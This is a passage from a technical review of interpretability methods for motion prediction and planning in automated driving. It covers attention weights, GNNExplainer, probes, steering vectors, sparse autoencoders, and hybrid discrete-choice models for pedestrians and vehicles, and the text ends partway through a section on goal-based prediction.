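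Training attention to look sensible makes it more plausible, but not necessarily faithful. If the training removed every difference between the weights and the rule's scores, anyone could compute the weights from positions and speeds without the network. Unlike an explanation computed afterwards, though, these weights are used to compute the forecast, so they would be faithful if the rest of the network relied on them.

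Baden tested something close to this by giving trained networks the wrong scores. The experiment used an older rule called SKGACN, and the figures are minADE in metres:

| Scores given to the network | Multiplied | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as in training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| One for a random agent, zero for the rest | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Equal | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The second row is the most revealing. In the multiplied version, a score of zero removes a neighbour from the average, whatever weight the network gave it. All the attention therefore goes to one agent picked at random, yet the error rose by only 3 cm. The gated network did slightly better with random scores than with correct ones, although it can partly fall back on its own weights.

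Baden concludes that this layer has limited influence, and suggests this is because many targets drive straight ahead and because the network may pass on only a small part of what the layer collects from the neighbours. Information about neighbours can also reach the forecast through earlier layers, which the rule does not constrain.

Baden measured only average errors. As in Roelofs and colleagues' deletions, larger changes in individual scenes could have nearly cancelled out. The results still show that this predictor's accuracy does not depend on sensible-looking attention weights.

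### Attention, masks and edited scenes on one model

*Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022), from the team that grouped candidate trajectories into readable behaviours, compares several explanation methods on a single predictor, XHGP. The predictor represents each nuScenes scene as a graph in which the nodes are lane segments, vehicles and pedestrians, and the links between them carry attention weights. It predicts six seconds ahead and has a minADE of 1.27 m with five candidates, practically the same as the model it builds on.

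They compared the attention with GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method for networks that work on graphs. For each forecast, it looks for the smallest part of the graph that still produces the same forecast. It multiplies every link by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers, which together form a mask *M*, to minimise

$$d(\hat{y}, y_M) + a_1\,\lVert M \rVert_1 + a_2\,H(M)$$

The first term is the distance between the original forecast and the one with the mask applied. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which penalizes keeping links. The third is the entropy, which is large for intermediate values and so pushes each link towards being fully in or fully out. A similar pair of terms selects among the input features. GNNExplainer repeats this search for every forecast, so it is much slower than reading attention weights.

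Attention and GNNExplainer mostly picked the same neighbours. GNNExplainer can also explain each candidate trajectory separately, which comes closer to showing why the network forecast one trajectory rather than another. In one scene at a T-junction, the pedestrians crossing the road mattered most for the candidate that turned right, while the surrounding cars mattered more for the candidate that went straight on than for the one that turned.

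Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also tested whether the selected parts of the graph were the ones the forecast needed:

| | GNNExplainer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast changed after removing the important parts | 47% | 57% |
| Forecast changed after keeping only the important parts | 97% | 96% |
| Share of the graph rated unimportant | 81% | 64% |

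The middle row counts against both methods, though the paper says only that their results are roughly equal. If an explanation had found everything that mattered, keeping only those parts should have left the forecast unchanged, but the forecast almost always changed. Removing the supposedly important parts made no difference in about half the cases.

The numbers are hard to interpret exactly. The test comes from classification, where two outputs are either the same or different, and the paper does not define how close two trajectories must be to count as the same. Keeping only the important parts also deletes much more of the graph than removing them does, so it should change more forecasts. A comparison with a random selection of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the choice of parts.

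Edited scenes avoid some of these difficulties because the question is more concrete. In one scene, the researchers moved a cyclist's track across the target's path and removed the car in front. Eight of the ten candidate trajectories slowed down sharply, and the other two turned right. When the researchers put the car back, the candidates still slowed but were less cautious, and followed it. In another scene, they placed a stopped vehicle in front of the target. Most candidates then turned right, but two unlikely ones left the road, and the least likely went straight on. When they placed a vehicle in the middle of a roundabout, the target slowed down, although some candidates seemed to overtake the vehicle.

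They also hid parts of the scene at random throughout the test set. These are the minADE figures with five candidates:

| Share still visible | Lanes hidden | Other agents hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

Hiding 5% of the lanes hurt XHGP's forecasts almost as much as hiding all the other agents. This is partly because XHGP is designed to forecast by choosing routes through the network of lanes.

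The methods agree on this broad point, since the graph analysis also ranked lanes as the most influential nodes. For individual neighbours, the paper compares only attention and GNNExplainer. The edits it reports are to other scenes, so they don't show whether moving or deleting the neighbour with the highest weight would have changed the forecast most. The table also helps explain why the agreement on neighbours means little by itself. Attention has to divide its weight among the neighbours present, even if the forecast would be nearly as accurate without any of them.

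Both tools assigned high importance to parked vehicles and pedestrians on the pavement, even though they did not affect what the target was doing. XHGP's map contains only lane centre lines, and Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suspect that the network used these agents to locate the edge of the road. Roelofs and colleagues had a similar suspicion about the models they ran on the Waymo scenes with deletions. A developer could test this by adding road edges to the map and checking whether the importance of these agents falls.

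Editing a scene gives the most trustworthy statement about a particular forecast of any of these methods. A statement such as "Eight of the ten candidates slow down if the cyclist crosses" is true of the network regardless of how it works internally. But somebody has to think of each edit, and a person who doesn't suspect that people on the pavement affect the forecast won't try moving them.

### Reading speed and direction inside the network

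Besides editing a network's inputs, researchers can probe its activations, or hidden states, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) examined three transformers trained on Waymo and Argoverse 2 data. Each represents the target's motion at every time step with 128 unlabeled numbers.

They first sorted the recordings into classes that people use, based on speed (low, moderate, high or backwards), direction (left, straight, right or stationary), acceleration and type of agent. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the class. A linear probe is a simple classifier that, here, multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a fixed factor and adds up the results. They blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the predictor, so that training the probe would not make the predictor's activations easier to read.

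On Waymo, the probe identified the speed class in 94.5% of cases, compared with 75.3% on Argoverse 2 with the same lengths of past and future. Wagner reports in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* that 62% of the Waymo examples and 53% of the Argoverse 2 examples have low speed, so a probe that always guessed "low" would be right that often. The speed probes clearly beat this baseline. The direction probe on Waymo also clearly beat its baseline, reaching about 80% when the most common class made up 49% of examples.

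The probes' success is unsurprising because the networks receive the agent's past speed and orientation as inputs, and the classes describe that same past motion. The probes show that this information remains in a simple form after several layers. They would be more informative about the network's reasoning if they found something that the input doesn't contain, such as whether a driver is about to give way.

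### Steering a forecast

The next step was to change the activations. To build a control vector for speed, Taş and Wagner:

1. paired examples of low and high speed and took the activations at the last observed step;
2. subtracted one activation from the other in each pair;
3. found the single direction *V* along which these differences varied most, using principal component analysis;
4. added a multiple of that direction to the activations at every time step while the network was making a forecast.

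In symbols, the last step is

$$H' = H + \tau V$$

where *H* stands for the original activations and τ sets the strength. They also refined *V* with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activation from them. They computed the direction from the features and translated it back.

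The speed vector works well on Waymo data. Setting τ to −50 slows forecasts by about 50%, and changes in τ correlate with changes in speed at 0.988 for the plain vector and 0.993 for the refined one. On a test set that Taş and Wagner altered so that everyone moved at roughly half speed, setting τ to −50 cut minADE from 3.27 m to 1.17 m without retraining. The forecasts also adapt to the map. When the vector sped up one car that the network expected to turn right, the forecast route changed but still followed the lanes.

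This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the intervention changes the output, so the later layers must respond to this direction. It is less certain that the direction represents only speed.

The vectors for speed, acceleration and agent type (from pedestrian to vehicle) are only 7 to 12 degrees apart, so moving along any one of them also means moving at least 98% as far along each of the others. Taş and Wagner expected the similarity, since vehicles are faster than pedestrians and accelerating agents end up faster. But it is a serious problem for an explanation, because the same change in the activations could be called "faster", "accelerating" or "more like a car". The vectors refined with the autoencoder were still only 7 to 10 degrees apart, although the autoencoder should have produced more distinct features.

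The direction vector shows the same overlap. In one example, Wagner applied it to a car that was turning left. Pushing the car further left made it speed up, and pushing it hard to the right made it stand still. Wagner suggests that drivers accelerate out of a bend, and that the push to the right cancelled the left turn in the car's past. The overlap with the speed vector may be a simpler explanation, if the angles between the vectors are similar in the Argoverse 2 model used in the example. The vector from left to right lies about 123 degrees from the speed vector, whereas unrelated directions would be 90 degrees apart. Each unit of movement to the left therefore includes about half a unit towards higher speed.

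How well a vector fits its name also depends on how researchers define the classes. Comparing speeds below 25 km/h with speeds above 50 km/h gave the correlation of 0.993. Comparing speeds of 25 to 50 km/h with speeds above 50 km/h gave 0.355, so the vector seems mainly to separate slow agents from the rest. On Argoverse 2, comparing low speeds with high speeds didn't give good results, and the vector that Taş and Wagner used instead could not reduce forecast speeds by more than 3%.

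Strong settings of τ produce forecasts that no longer make sense. Wagner measured how winding the predicted paths were, on a scale where a U-turn scores about 1.6. At τ = −200, pedestrians' paths scored above 2. Wagner recommends checking every modified trajectory for signs like this winding.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can detect only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder can learn features from thousands of scenes without labels, but people then have to work out what each feature means.

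Motzkus and colleagues did this with a half-size version of Wayformer, trained on four driving datasets. Their autoencoder has 49,152 features. At most 128 are active in any scene, and about 27,000 were ever active. To interpret a feature, they looked for what the scenes that activated it most had in common. One feature seemed to represent crowded scenes with pedestrians on the pavement, and another a slight right turn along a lane.

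The scenes that activated feature 6958 most strongly all showed left turns, and raising its value shifted forecasts to the left whatever the scene. Motzkus and colleagues regard this as a security risk, since an attacker might find an input that activates the feature. Feature 23899 appeared to respond to one specific scenario, so the network may have memorised it.

A developer would want to know that the model had memorised this scenario, which an error score or an attention weight would probably not have revealed. She could then remove the scenario from the training data, retrain the model and see whether other forecasts got worse.

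Labelling the features takes considerable work, however. Image researchers can have another model label their features, but Motzkus and colleagues had to inspect scenes by hand, and some features had no clear meaning. Grouping features that tend to be active together shortens the search, but there is no list of correct meanings to check the labels against. Passing the activations through the autoencoder also changes the forecasts being explained, by 26 cm on average. This is small next to the network's average error of 135 cm but much larger than some of the effects of single neighbours.

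The most recent work of this kind concerns a planner, so it is evidence about a car's own decisions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that uses a single front camera, its own past motion and a route instruction such as "left". It combines these inputs in one vector of 384 numbers, which it uses to propose and score trajectories. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which had not been given any categories, fell into four groups: left turns, right turns, slow or stopped driving straight ahead, and fast driving straight ahead. The researchers could tell the route instruction from the most active group alone in 98.3% of scenes.

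The planner had received this information as an input, just as it had received speed. The many scenes with a route straight ahead also raise the overall figure, because accuracy was 99.8% on those scenes and 86.4% on right turns.

Gagvani and colleagues then checked how much the features depended on what the camera saw. They combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two histories of the car's own motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so came from the instruction and the car's past motion. That share is probably higher than in ordinary driving, because the experiment paired each image with all three instructions, including turns the road may not have allowed. Still, explanations that describe only what is in the picture may leave out much of what determines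 the features.

Changing a single feature shifted the planned path sideways, bent it or made the car brake, and larger changes had larger effects. Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its proposals, which reduced the selection error by 3.44%. An equivalent correction without the features did less well. This shows that the features contain useful information about the planner's mistakes, but the planner itself may not have used that information.

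### Why a feature that can be read and steered is still not a reason

A network can carry information without using it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines this in robots that follow instructions. It changes an instruction from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, and trains probes to read the current target from the robot's internal representation of the instruction. Finding "milk" there shows only that the word is available, and the robot may still reach for the ketchup.

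Probes can also find the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which studies language models and a small artificial task, reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour directions that the model doesn't use. Steering partly guards against this, because shifting activations along an unused direction won't change the forecast.

But steering answers a different question from the one about a particular forecast. Suppose that a network has a feature for an active indicator, and that raising it by one unit raises the probability of a turn by 0.2. At the junction, the oncoming car isn't indicating and the feature is at zero. A researcher can push the probability from 0.7 to 0.9 by raising the feature, and would have a fine demonstration of control. The feature still contributed nothing to the 0.7. To first order, its contribution compared with some other scene is

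$$\text{effect per unit} \times (\text{value here} - \text{value in the other scene})$$

and steering measures only the first factor. Large settings of τ make this worse, because they can take the activations to values that no real scene produces.

Sometimes the feature just repeats the forecast. If Wayformer predicts a left turn and feature 6958 is active, saying "the left-turn feature was active" only describes the output one step before it appears. A developer would have to trace the feature back to the input to find out whether the car's angle, the lane marking or a gap in the traffic activated it. Motzkus and colleagues mention this tracing as a possible use but did not do it.

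*Pretty Linear Liars* uses a test that would suit particular forecasts better. It takes a prompt about somebody born in the 1920s and another about somebody born in the 1980s, and replaces only the part of the first activation that lies along the supposed birth-year direction *v*:

$$\Delta a = \left(v^{\top} a_{\text{source}} - v^{\top} a_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The size of the change comes from a real example, so nobody has to choose a value for τ.

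For the junction, the base would be the scene with the oncoming car still rolling at 5 m/s, and the source would be a similar scene in which it had almost stopped. If swapping the speed component alone lowered the probability of a turn from 0.7 to 0.4, the network would have used that component in this forecast, and the drop would measure its effect. With Taş and Wagner's vectors, a developer could not yet call the component "speed", because the angles suggest that the same swap would also make the car look slightly more like a pedestrian.

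## Can a predictor be built so that its choices follow from stated rules?

Interpreting a predictor's internal features after training takes a lot of effort, and the results are often uncertain. A designer can instead decide before training what some of the predictor's numbers will mean. Kothari and colleagues did this for pedestrians. At every step, their model scores a few possible movements with hand-written rules, adds scores from a neural network and picks a movement. The rule scores help produce the forecast, so nobody has to reconstruct them later. How much of the forecast they explain depends on what the network adds.

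### A walker's next step as a choice

The rules come from discrete choice modelling, which transport researchers use to predict, for example, whether a commuter will take the car or the train. Each option *k* has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the person choosing:

$$U_k = \sum_j \beta_j x_{jk} + \varepsilon_k$$

The $x_{jk}$ are measurable properties of the option, such as its price and travel time, and the weights $\beta_j$ are fitted to observed choices. The random term $\varepsilon_k$ stands for everything the researcher can't observe. In this model, people take the option with the highest utility, but the researcher can only predict probabilities because of the random term. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), those probabilities are the softmax of the measurable parts of the utilities.

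These models are appealing because their weights can be interpreted. If one more minute on the train lowers its utility as much as an extra 50 centimes on the fare, the traveller values a minute at 50 centimes.

Kothari and colleagues treat a pedestrian's next step, 0.4 seconds long, as such a choice. The options are 15 anchors, which combine five directions with three speeds. The anchors turn with the walker and scale with her current speed, so "slightly left, slower" always means relative to how she is moving now. Four rules score them:

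- **Keep direction:** people tend to carry on the way they are going.
- **Avoid occupied space:** a direction with people nearby is less attractive, and more so the closer they are to the anchor.
- **Follow a leader:** people tend to follow somebody heading the same way, and speed up or slow down to match.
- **Avoid collisions:** an anchor loses attraction if somebody is coming at it head-on.

The rule score of anchor *k* is

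$$u_k = \beta_{dir}\,dir_k + \beta_{occ}\,occ_k + \beta_{col}\,col_k + \beta_{acc}\,L_{k,acc} + \beta_{dec}\,L_{k,dec}$$

where the last two terms belong to the leader rule, one for speeding up and one for slowing down. Training sets the five weights. The constants that shape the rules, such as how quickly an effect fades with distance, come from the older pedestrian models by Antonini, Robin and their colleagues.

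Suppose, with invented numbers and only three anchors, that someone is walking straight towards the target. Collision avoidance takes 1.5 points off both "straight" and "slow", and keeping direction takes 0.5 off "left". The scores are −1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Only differences matter in a softmax, so 1.5 can be added to each, which gives 0 for straight, 1 for left and 0 for slow. The probability of going left is

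$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{0}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.58$$

and the other two get 21% each. The model can also account for its preference exactly. Left beats straight by one point, made up of 1.5 points for avoiding the collision minus 0.5 for changing direction.

The softmax suits anchors less well than it suits cars and trains, because neighbouring anchors are nearly the same option. If straight and left each have a probability of 50% and a designer splits left into two almost identical anchors with the same utility, the softmax gives each of the three anchors a probability of one third. Going left is now twice as likely as going straight, although nothing about the walker has changed. Robin and colleagues' pedestrian model used the cross-nested logit, a more complicated formula that lets options overlap. Kothari and colleagues chose the simpler softmax. *From GEV to ResLogit* (2026) returns to the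 problem for pedestrians and compares classic choice models that allow overlap with a hybrid in which a network learns how neighbouring movements affect each other.

### What the network adds

Hand-written rules look only at the current moment and at simple encounters. Kothari and colleagues therefore add two neural scores for each anchor, *h* from the walker's past motion and *p* from all the neighbours:

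$$s_k = u_k + h_k + p_k$$

A softmax then turns these totals into probabilities.

If the two neural scores in the example add up to 2 for straight and 0 for each of the other anchors, the totals are 2 for straight, 1 for left and 0 for slow. The model now gives straight a probability of 67%, left 24% and slow 9%. Straight comes out ahead because its two-point lead from the network outweighs the one-point lead that left still has from the rules.

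A faithful explanation of this forecast would be that the neural scores favoured going straight, for reasons nobody can interpret, and outweighed the rule against collisions. Somebody who saw only the rule scores would learn that the model accounts for the oncoming person, even though it forecasts a path straight towards her. The training objective does not limit how large the neural scores can become.

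The network has a second job. Fifteen anchors are too coarse for an accurate path, so an LSTM supplies a correction for each one, called the residual. The predicted position is

$$\text{last position} + \text{anchor} + \text{residual}$$

with a bell-shaped distribution around it, as in Social LSTM. During training, only the anchor closest to the person's real movement counts at each step. The model is rewarded for giving that anchor a high probability and for correcting it accurately. To make a forecast, it takes the most probable anchor, adds its residual and then, again like Social LSTM, continues from the predicted position, for twelve steps in all.

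Kothari and colleagues intend the anchors to cover the possible movements well enough that the residuals stay small, but the training objective doesn't enforce this either. Suppose a walker covers 0.5 m per step and the "slow" anchor covers 0.25 m. A forward residual of 0.2 m would bring her step back up to 0.45 m, and the stated choice, slowing down behind a leader, would no longer describe the predicted path. A designer could prevent this by capping the residual at half the distance to the next anchor.

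The explanation also comes in twelve parts, one for each step, and no part explains the path as a whole. From the second step on, the explanations refer to positions the model itself predicted.

### Do the rules improve the forecasts?

Kothari and colleagues tested the hybrid on TrajNet++, where the true paths never collide. From 3.6 seconds of observed motion, it predicted the next 4.8 seconds. On synthetic scenes, its average displacement error (ADE) was 0.22 m, against 0.25 m for Social LSTM. On real scenes, its ADE was about 9% worse, at 0.62 m against 0.57 m. However, its predicted paths collided with a neighbour in 4.2% of the real scenes, compared with 5.5% for Social LSTM. They conclude that the model explains its predictions "without compromising the accuracy".

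The anchors require one preparatory step that has nothing to do with rules. Before every prediction, the model rotates the scene so that the walker faces the same way. Kothari and colleagues applied this direction normalisation to ordinary networks too, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model | Synthetic: ADE | Synthetic: collisions | Real: ADE | Real: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 0.25 | 1.2% | 0.57 | 5.5% |
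| LSTM, normalised | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.62 | 4.5% |
| CVAE, normalised | 0.23 | 0.5% | 0.62 | 4.2% |
| Social GAN, normalised | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.64 | 4.0% |
| Hybrid with rules | 0.22 | 0.4% | 0.62 | 4.2% |

The CVAE (conditional variational autoencoder) is another network that generates varied samples. The normalised LSTM merges the neighbours slightly differently on the two datasets.

Nearly all of the difference between the hybrid and Social LSTM comes from rotating the scene. On real data, a normalised LSTM without any rules has the same ADE as the hybrid, the same FDE of 1.32 m and almost as few collisions. Social GAN has slightly fewer. On synthetic data, the normalised LSTM beats the hybrid on both ADE and FDE. When only the best of three forecasts is scored, the error on real data is 0.58 m for the hybrid and 0.51 m for normalised Social GAN.

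The comparison supports a modest version of the accuracy claim. Once a designer has accepted the rotation, adding rules barely reduces the accuracy of single forecasts. But the comparison also shows that the lower collision rate isn't evidence that the rules contribute to it. A network can get the same results alone, so the network inside the hybrid might be doing so too. Kothari and colleagues could have tested this by setting the trained hybrid's rule scores to zero and measuring how much worse it gets, but their tables don't include that test.

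### Three scenes as evidence

Kothari and colleagues explain the model's forecasts in three scenes with coloured maps of how each rule and the network score the 15 anchors. In one, several people are approaching the target. The scores for collision avoidance and occupied space strongly favour one side, and the model correctly forecasts a left turn at constant speed. In another, someone is walking close in front of the target. The network's scores favour constant speed, but the leader rule outweighs them, and the model forecasts that the target will slow down.

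The remaining scene looks similar, except that the leader rule is weaker. The network's scores outweigh it, and the model predicts that the target will walk on as before. Kothari and colleagues present this as the rules and the network working well together, but it fails to give a reader the reason for the forecast, because the network's unlabelled scores decided it. The maps do at least show that this happened, which an attention weight or a plausibility rating would not.

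Three selected scenes can't show how often the network determines the choice. Because the model computes *u*, *h* and *p* separately at every step, a researcher could count how often the anchor ranked first by the rules matches the model's choice, and how often the choice would change without the rules. If the two matched in 95% of steps only because both were "straight on", the second count would show this.

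*Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models* (2025) adds a graph neural network to a readable model of how drivers in Tokyo choose their routes, and describes the tradeoff between accuracy and transparency more cautiously. It reports that the neural part makes the model more accurate but less transparent, as in other hybrids, and that the readable part only partially preserves interpretability.

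### When a rule's weight keeps its meaning

Even in a scene where the collision rule has the largest score, the name on the score may be wrong. A network that can work out the rule's value from its own inputs can add to it or cancel it. For any number *c*,

$$\beta x + r = (\beta + c)\,x + (r - c\,x)$$

where *x* is the rule's value and *r* is the neural score. The two sides always give the same forecast. In the example, the rules scored 0, 1, 0 and the network 2, 0, 0. Doubling the rule weights gives 0, 2, 0, and a network that scores 2, −1, 0 restores the total. Reversing their signs gives 0, −1, 0, with a network that scores 2, 2, 0. In the last version, the "avoid collisions" rule draws people towards a collision, and the model's ADE, FDE and NLL are still exactly what they were.

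The problem of the two predictors at the kerb can also arise inside one model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of it occurs in models of consumer and travel choices in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*. If the network's input reveals an option's cost and the network is flexible enough, training both parts together has a range of equally good solutions, and the starting values determine which one training reaches.

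Kothari and colleagues took their way of adding the two parts from Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*. This framework, the learning multinomial logit, has a condition attached. The network must not respond to any variable *x* whose weight is supposed to be readable:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = 0$$

In practice, the designer divides the variables into two sets and gives each part of the model only one of them.

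Sifringer and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by simulating people whose true weights they knew. Each person chose between two options. Three variables affected the choice in a simple way, and two others mattered only through their product, which an analyst might well overlook. The researchers fitted several models to 1,000 simulated choices and repeated this 100 times. The errors are averages for two of the true weights:

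| Model | Error in first weight | Error in second weight | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula, no network | 6% | 14% | 77% |
| Ordinary choice model | 27% | 27% | 66% |
| With network, separate variables | 7% | 15% | 76% |
| With network, shared variables | 60% | 74% | 75% |

The hybrid with separate variables recovered the weights almost as well as a model given the correct formula. The hybrid with shared variables did worse than the ordinary model, and its ratio of the two weights, which usually matters more to a transport researcher, was off by 460% on average. Yet the two hybrids differed by only one percentage point in correct predictions.

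In the successful case, Sifringer and colleagues gave the network exactly the two variables whose product the simple formula missed. Someone working with real people would not know which variables those are. The result also depended on the correlation between the two sets of variables. Up to about 0.4, the weights were practically as good as with the correct formula, and up to about 0.8 they were still better than the ordinary model's.

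In the pedestrian hybrid, the neighbours' positions and movements determine the scores for occupied space, collisions and leaders, and are also the input to *p*. The condition therefore fails for every rule about other people. Kothari and colleagues cite the framework as a way to keep the rules interpretable but don't discuss the shared inputs.

The "keep direction" rule has a different problem. Because the anchors turn with the walker, the angle between "slightly left" and her current direction is always the same, regardless of who she is or who is near her. The rule therefore gives each anchor a fixed score, which a network can learn without any input, so we can learn little from the rule's weight about whether a particular person is going straight on for a reason.

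### How to stop the network from taking over

Sifringer and Alahi, two of the three researchers behind the pedestrian hybrid, later examined the overlap in *Images in Discrete Choice Modeling* (2023). They used answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car with failed brakes should hit. They first predicted the answers with a readable model, which took a list of the characters at risk as input, and then added an image network that took a picture of the same characters.

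With the weight for "girl" set to 1, the weight for "criminal" was 0.15 in the readable model and 0.46 in the hybrid. The weight for "large woman" fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Correct predictions rose from 78.1% to 79.4%.

Next, they deleted men from the list but not from the pictures. Ideally the network would have learned only about the missing men, and the readable part would have accounted for the rest. The network corrected many of the errors caused by the omission, but it also learned about characters still on the list, and the weight for "criminal" became negative. The total deviation from the correct weights across all the characters was 4.25 without the network and 2.87 with it.

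Sifringer and Alahi tried two network designs to separate new information from information already on the list, but the total deviation was still 3.40 with one and 2.58 with the other. They succeeded by painting the listed characters out of the pictures, so that the network received only the men. The deviation then fell to 0.18, while correct predictions fell to 78.3%. Tappy-Sifringer's 2024 thesis on these hybrids, *Bridging Discrete Choice Modeling and Neural Networks*, also treats overlapping information as a risk to readable weights.

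The equivalent for pedestrians would be to hide the neighbours from the network. That would defeat much of the network's purpose, since Kothari and colleagues added it partly to capture encounters too subtle for the rules. It also might not be enough, because the target's past motion would still carry traces of the neighbours if the target had already begun to slow down for one of them.

Other researchers leave the network as it is during training and correct the weights afterwards. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, trains both parts together, then finds the part of the neural output that a weighted sum of the readable variables could have produced and moves it into their weights, which doesn't change any forecast. If a rule has a weight of −1 and the network has learned −2 times the same rule plus something unrelated, the rule ends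 up with a weight of −3 and the network keeps the unrelated part. The correction can matter a great deal. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), which used a different type of data, the network had captured almost everything that belonged to the readable part before the correction.

This makes the weights unique, but they may not reflect what the predictor actually uses. Suppose a hybrid has a rule about approaching cars with a weight of zero, and its network behaves like Predictor B at the kerb. In those recordings a car is present exactly when someone is slowing, so the correction would move the whole effect to the car rule. The explanation would then be "because a car is approaching", even though the network ignores cars.

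Wang and colleagues prefer to fit the rules first, freeze their weights and then train the network, so that training cannot change the ratios between the weights. In their tests on travel and shopping choices, the frozen hybrid was 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the readable model alone, and its accuracy was within one point of that of the large network whose predictions it used.

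Freezing also preserves the simple model's errors, which averaged 27% in the simulation above. The guarantee holds only while the network's input stays fixed. To find out whether the forecast would change without the oncoming person, a developer has to remove that person from the whole model's input. The network then produces new scores too, so the frozen weight no longer gives the answer.

### The same design for cars

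*Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios* (Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to vehicles. Its model makes one choice instead of twelve. It scores 15 possible positions three seconds ahead, takes the six best as goals, and uses a network to generate a path for each. It keeps three of the rules, drops the one about leaders, and receives no map.

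They also tested the model with only the network or only the rules choosing the goals, which Kothari and colleagues had not done. These are the results on the INTERACTION dataset for the better of two ways to lay out the goals, with errors in metres:

| Goals chosen by | minADE | minFDE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | 0.23 | 0.69 | 6.1% |
| Network | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.5% |
| Rules | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.4% |
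| Rules and network | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the reduction in collisions comes from having goals. In this layout, three hand-written rules chose goals at least as well as the network did, and adding the network to the rules reduced the error by one centimetre. Ghoul and colleagues write that the rules alone gave the worst results, but that is true only of the other layout, in which the goals spread out with the car's speed and the rules had an error of 0.24 m against the network's 0.22 m.

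A designer who wants choices to follow from stated rules could therefore consider leaving the neural term out of the choice. The rules alone would then choose the goal, though a network would still draw the path. The evidence for doing this is weaker than the table suggests. The models select six of 15 goals and only the best path is scored, so they can score well even if the rules don't rank the goals well. The rule for keeping direction again gives the goals the same scores in every scene, so part of the success may come from a fixed preference for goals straight ahead. The models are also some way behind the best on this dataset. SAN, a network that does use a map, had a minADE of 0.10 m.

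The fitted weights suggest that the network took over part of the rules' work:

| Goals chosen by | Keep direction | Avoid collisions | Occupied space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | −6.7 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Rules and network | −2.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

When a network adds new information to a choice model, the readable weights usually grow because the model attributes less of each choice to chance. In Sifringer and colleagues' analysis of a Swiss travel survey, where the network had separate variables, the weight for cost nearly doubled, from −0.70 to −1.38. Here, where the inputs are shared, all three weights shrank by more than half.

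The weight on occupied space is positive in both rows, which means that drivers seek out places with other vehicles, when it should be negative. Ghoul and colleagues call this incoherent and suggest that many vehicles may have been heading for the same place. Since the model has no map, it may also have used the other cars to infer where the road was, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected of their networks. Either way, a passenger given an explanation generated from this rule would read that the car ahead is expected to go somewhere because it is crowded.

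The readable weight at least revealed the problem, which would not have been visible from the errors. Ghoul and colleagues also tried a version of the rule that uses where the neighbours would be in three seconds at constant speed. Its weight had the expected sign, −0.1 in the hybrid, and collisions fell to 1.2%, but minADE rose to 0.21 m.

Two illustrated scenes serve as evidence of interpretability. In one, the network has the most influence on the goal. In the other, the direction and collision rules counteract the network and prevent a wrong choice.

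*Interpretable Long Term Waypoint-Based Trajectory Prediction Model* (Ghoul, Yahiaoui and Nashashibi, 2023) adds a destination, called a waypoint, to the earlier hybrid model. Two further rules favour goals close to the waypoint and in its direction. On three-second forecasts with Waymo data, minADE fell to 0.272 m, from 0.306 m for the earlier hybrid and 0.314 m for a network without goals. But the waypoint is the vehicle's true position after eight seconds, taken from the recording. A self-driving car may have its own route from its navigation system, so the result has some relevance to planning. The car has no such information about other drivers, so the result is less relevant to predicting their movements.

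The weights for collisions and occupied space were −0.05 and −0.06, which the researchers call not significant. By their formula, a vehicle exactly on a goal has an occupancy of 1, so it lowers the odds of that goal by only about 6%. Avoiding occupied space would be a plausible explanation for many of this model's forecasts, but it is almost never the actual reason for one. The network still receives the neighbours' tracks, and any influence they have on the choice of goal comes almost entirely through the network's scores.

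## Can goals, physics, stored examples or traffic law carry the explanation instead?

The oncoming car from the earlier junction example has slowed from 12 to 5 metres per second. A person watching might explain this by where the driver wants to go, how hard she is braking, how other cars have moved at such places, or the rule that she must give way before turning left. Researchers have built predictors around each of these ideas. As in the discrete choice hybrid, a readable quantity helps produce the forecast, but a neural network often computes much of the rest of it.

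### Working out the destination

IGP2, the planner whose decisions CEMA explains, also forecasts other vehicles. As Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe, it lists the places a vehicle could be heading for, such as the exits of a junction, and plans two routes to each. One is the best route from the vehicle's first observed position. The other follows the vehicle's actual track up to now and then continues in the best possible way. Both routes get a reward that depends on travel time, smoothness and distance from the vehicle ahead. The likelihood of the track, if the goal is *G*, is

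$$L(\text{track} \mid G) = e^{\beta(\bar{r} - \hat{r})}$$

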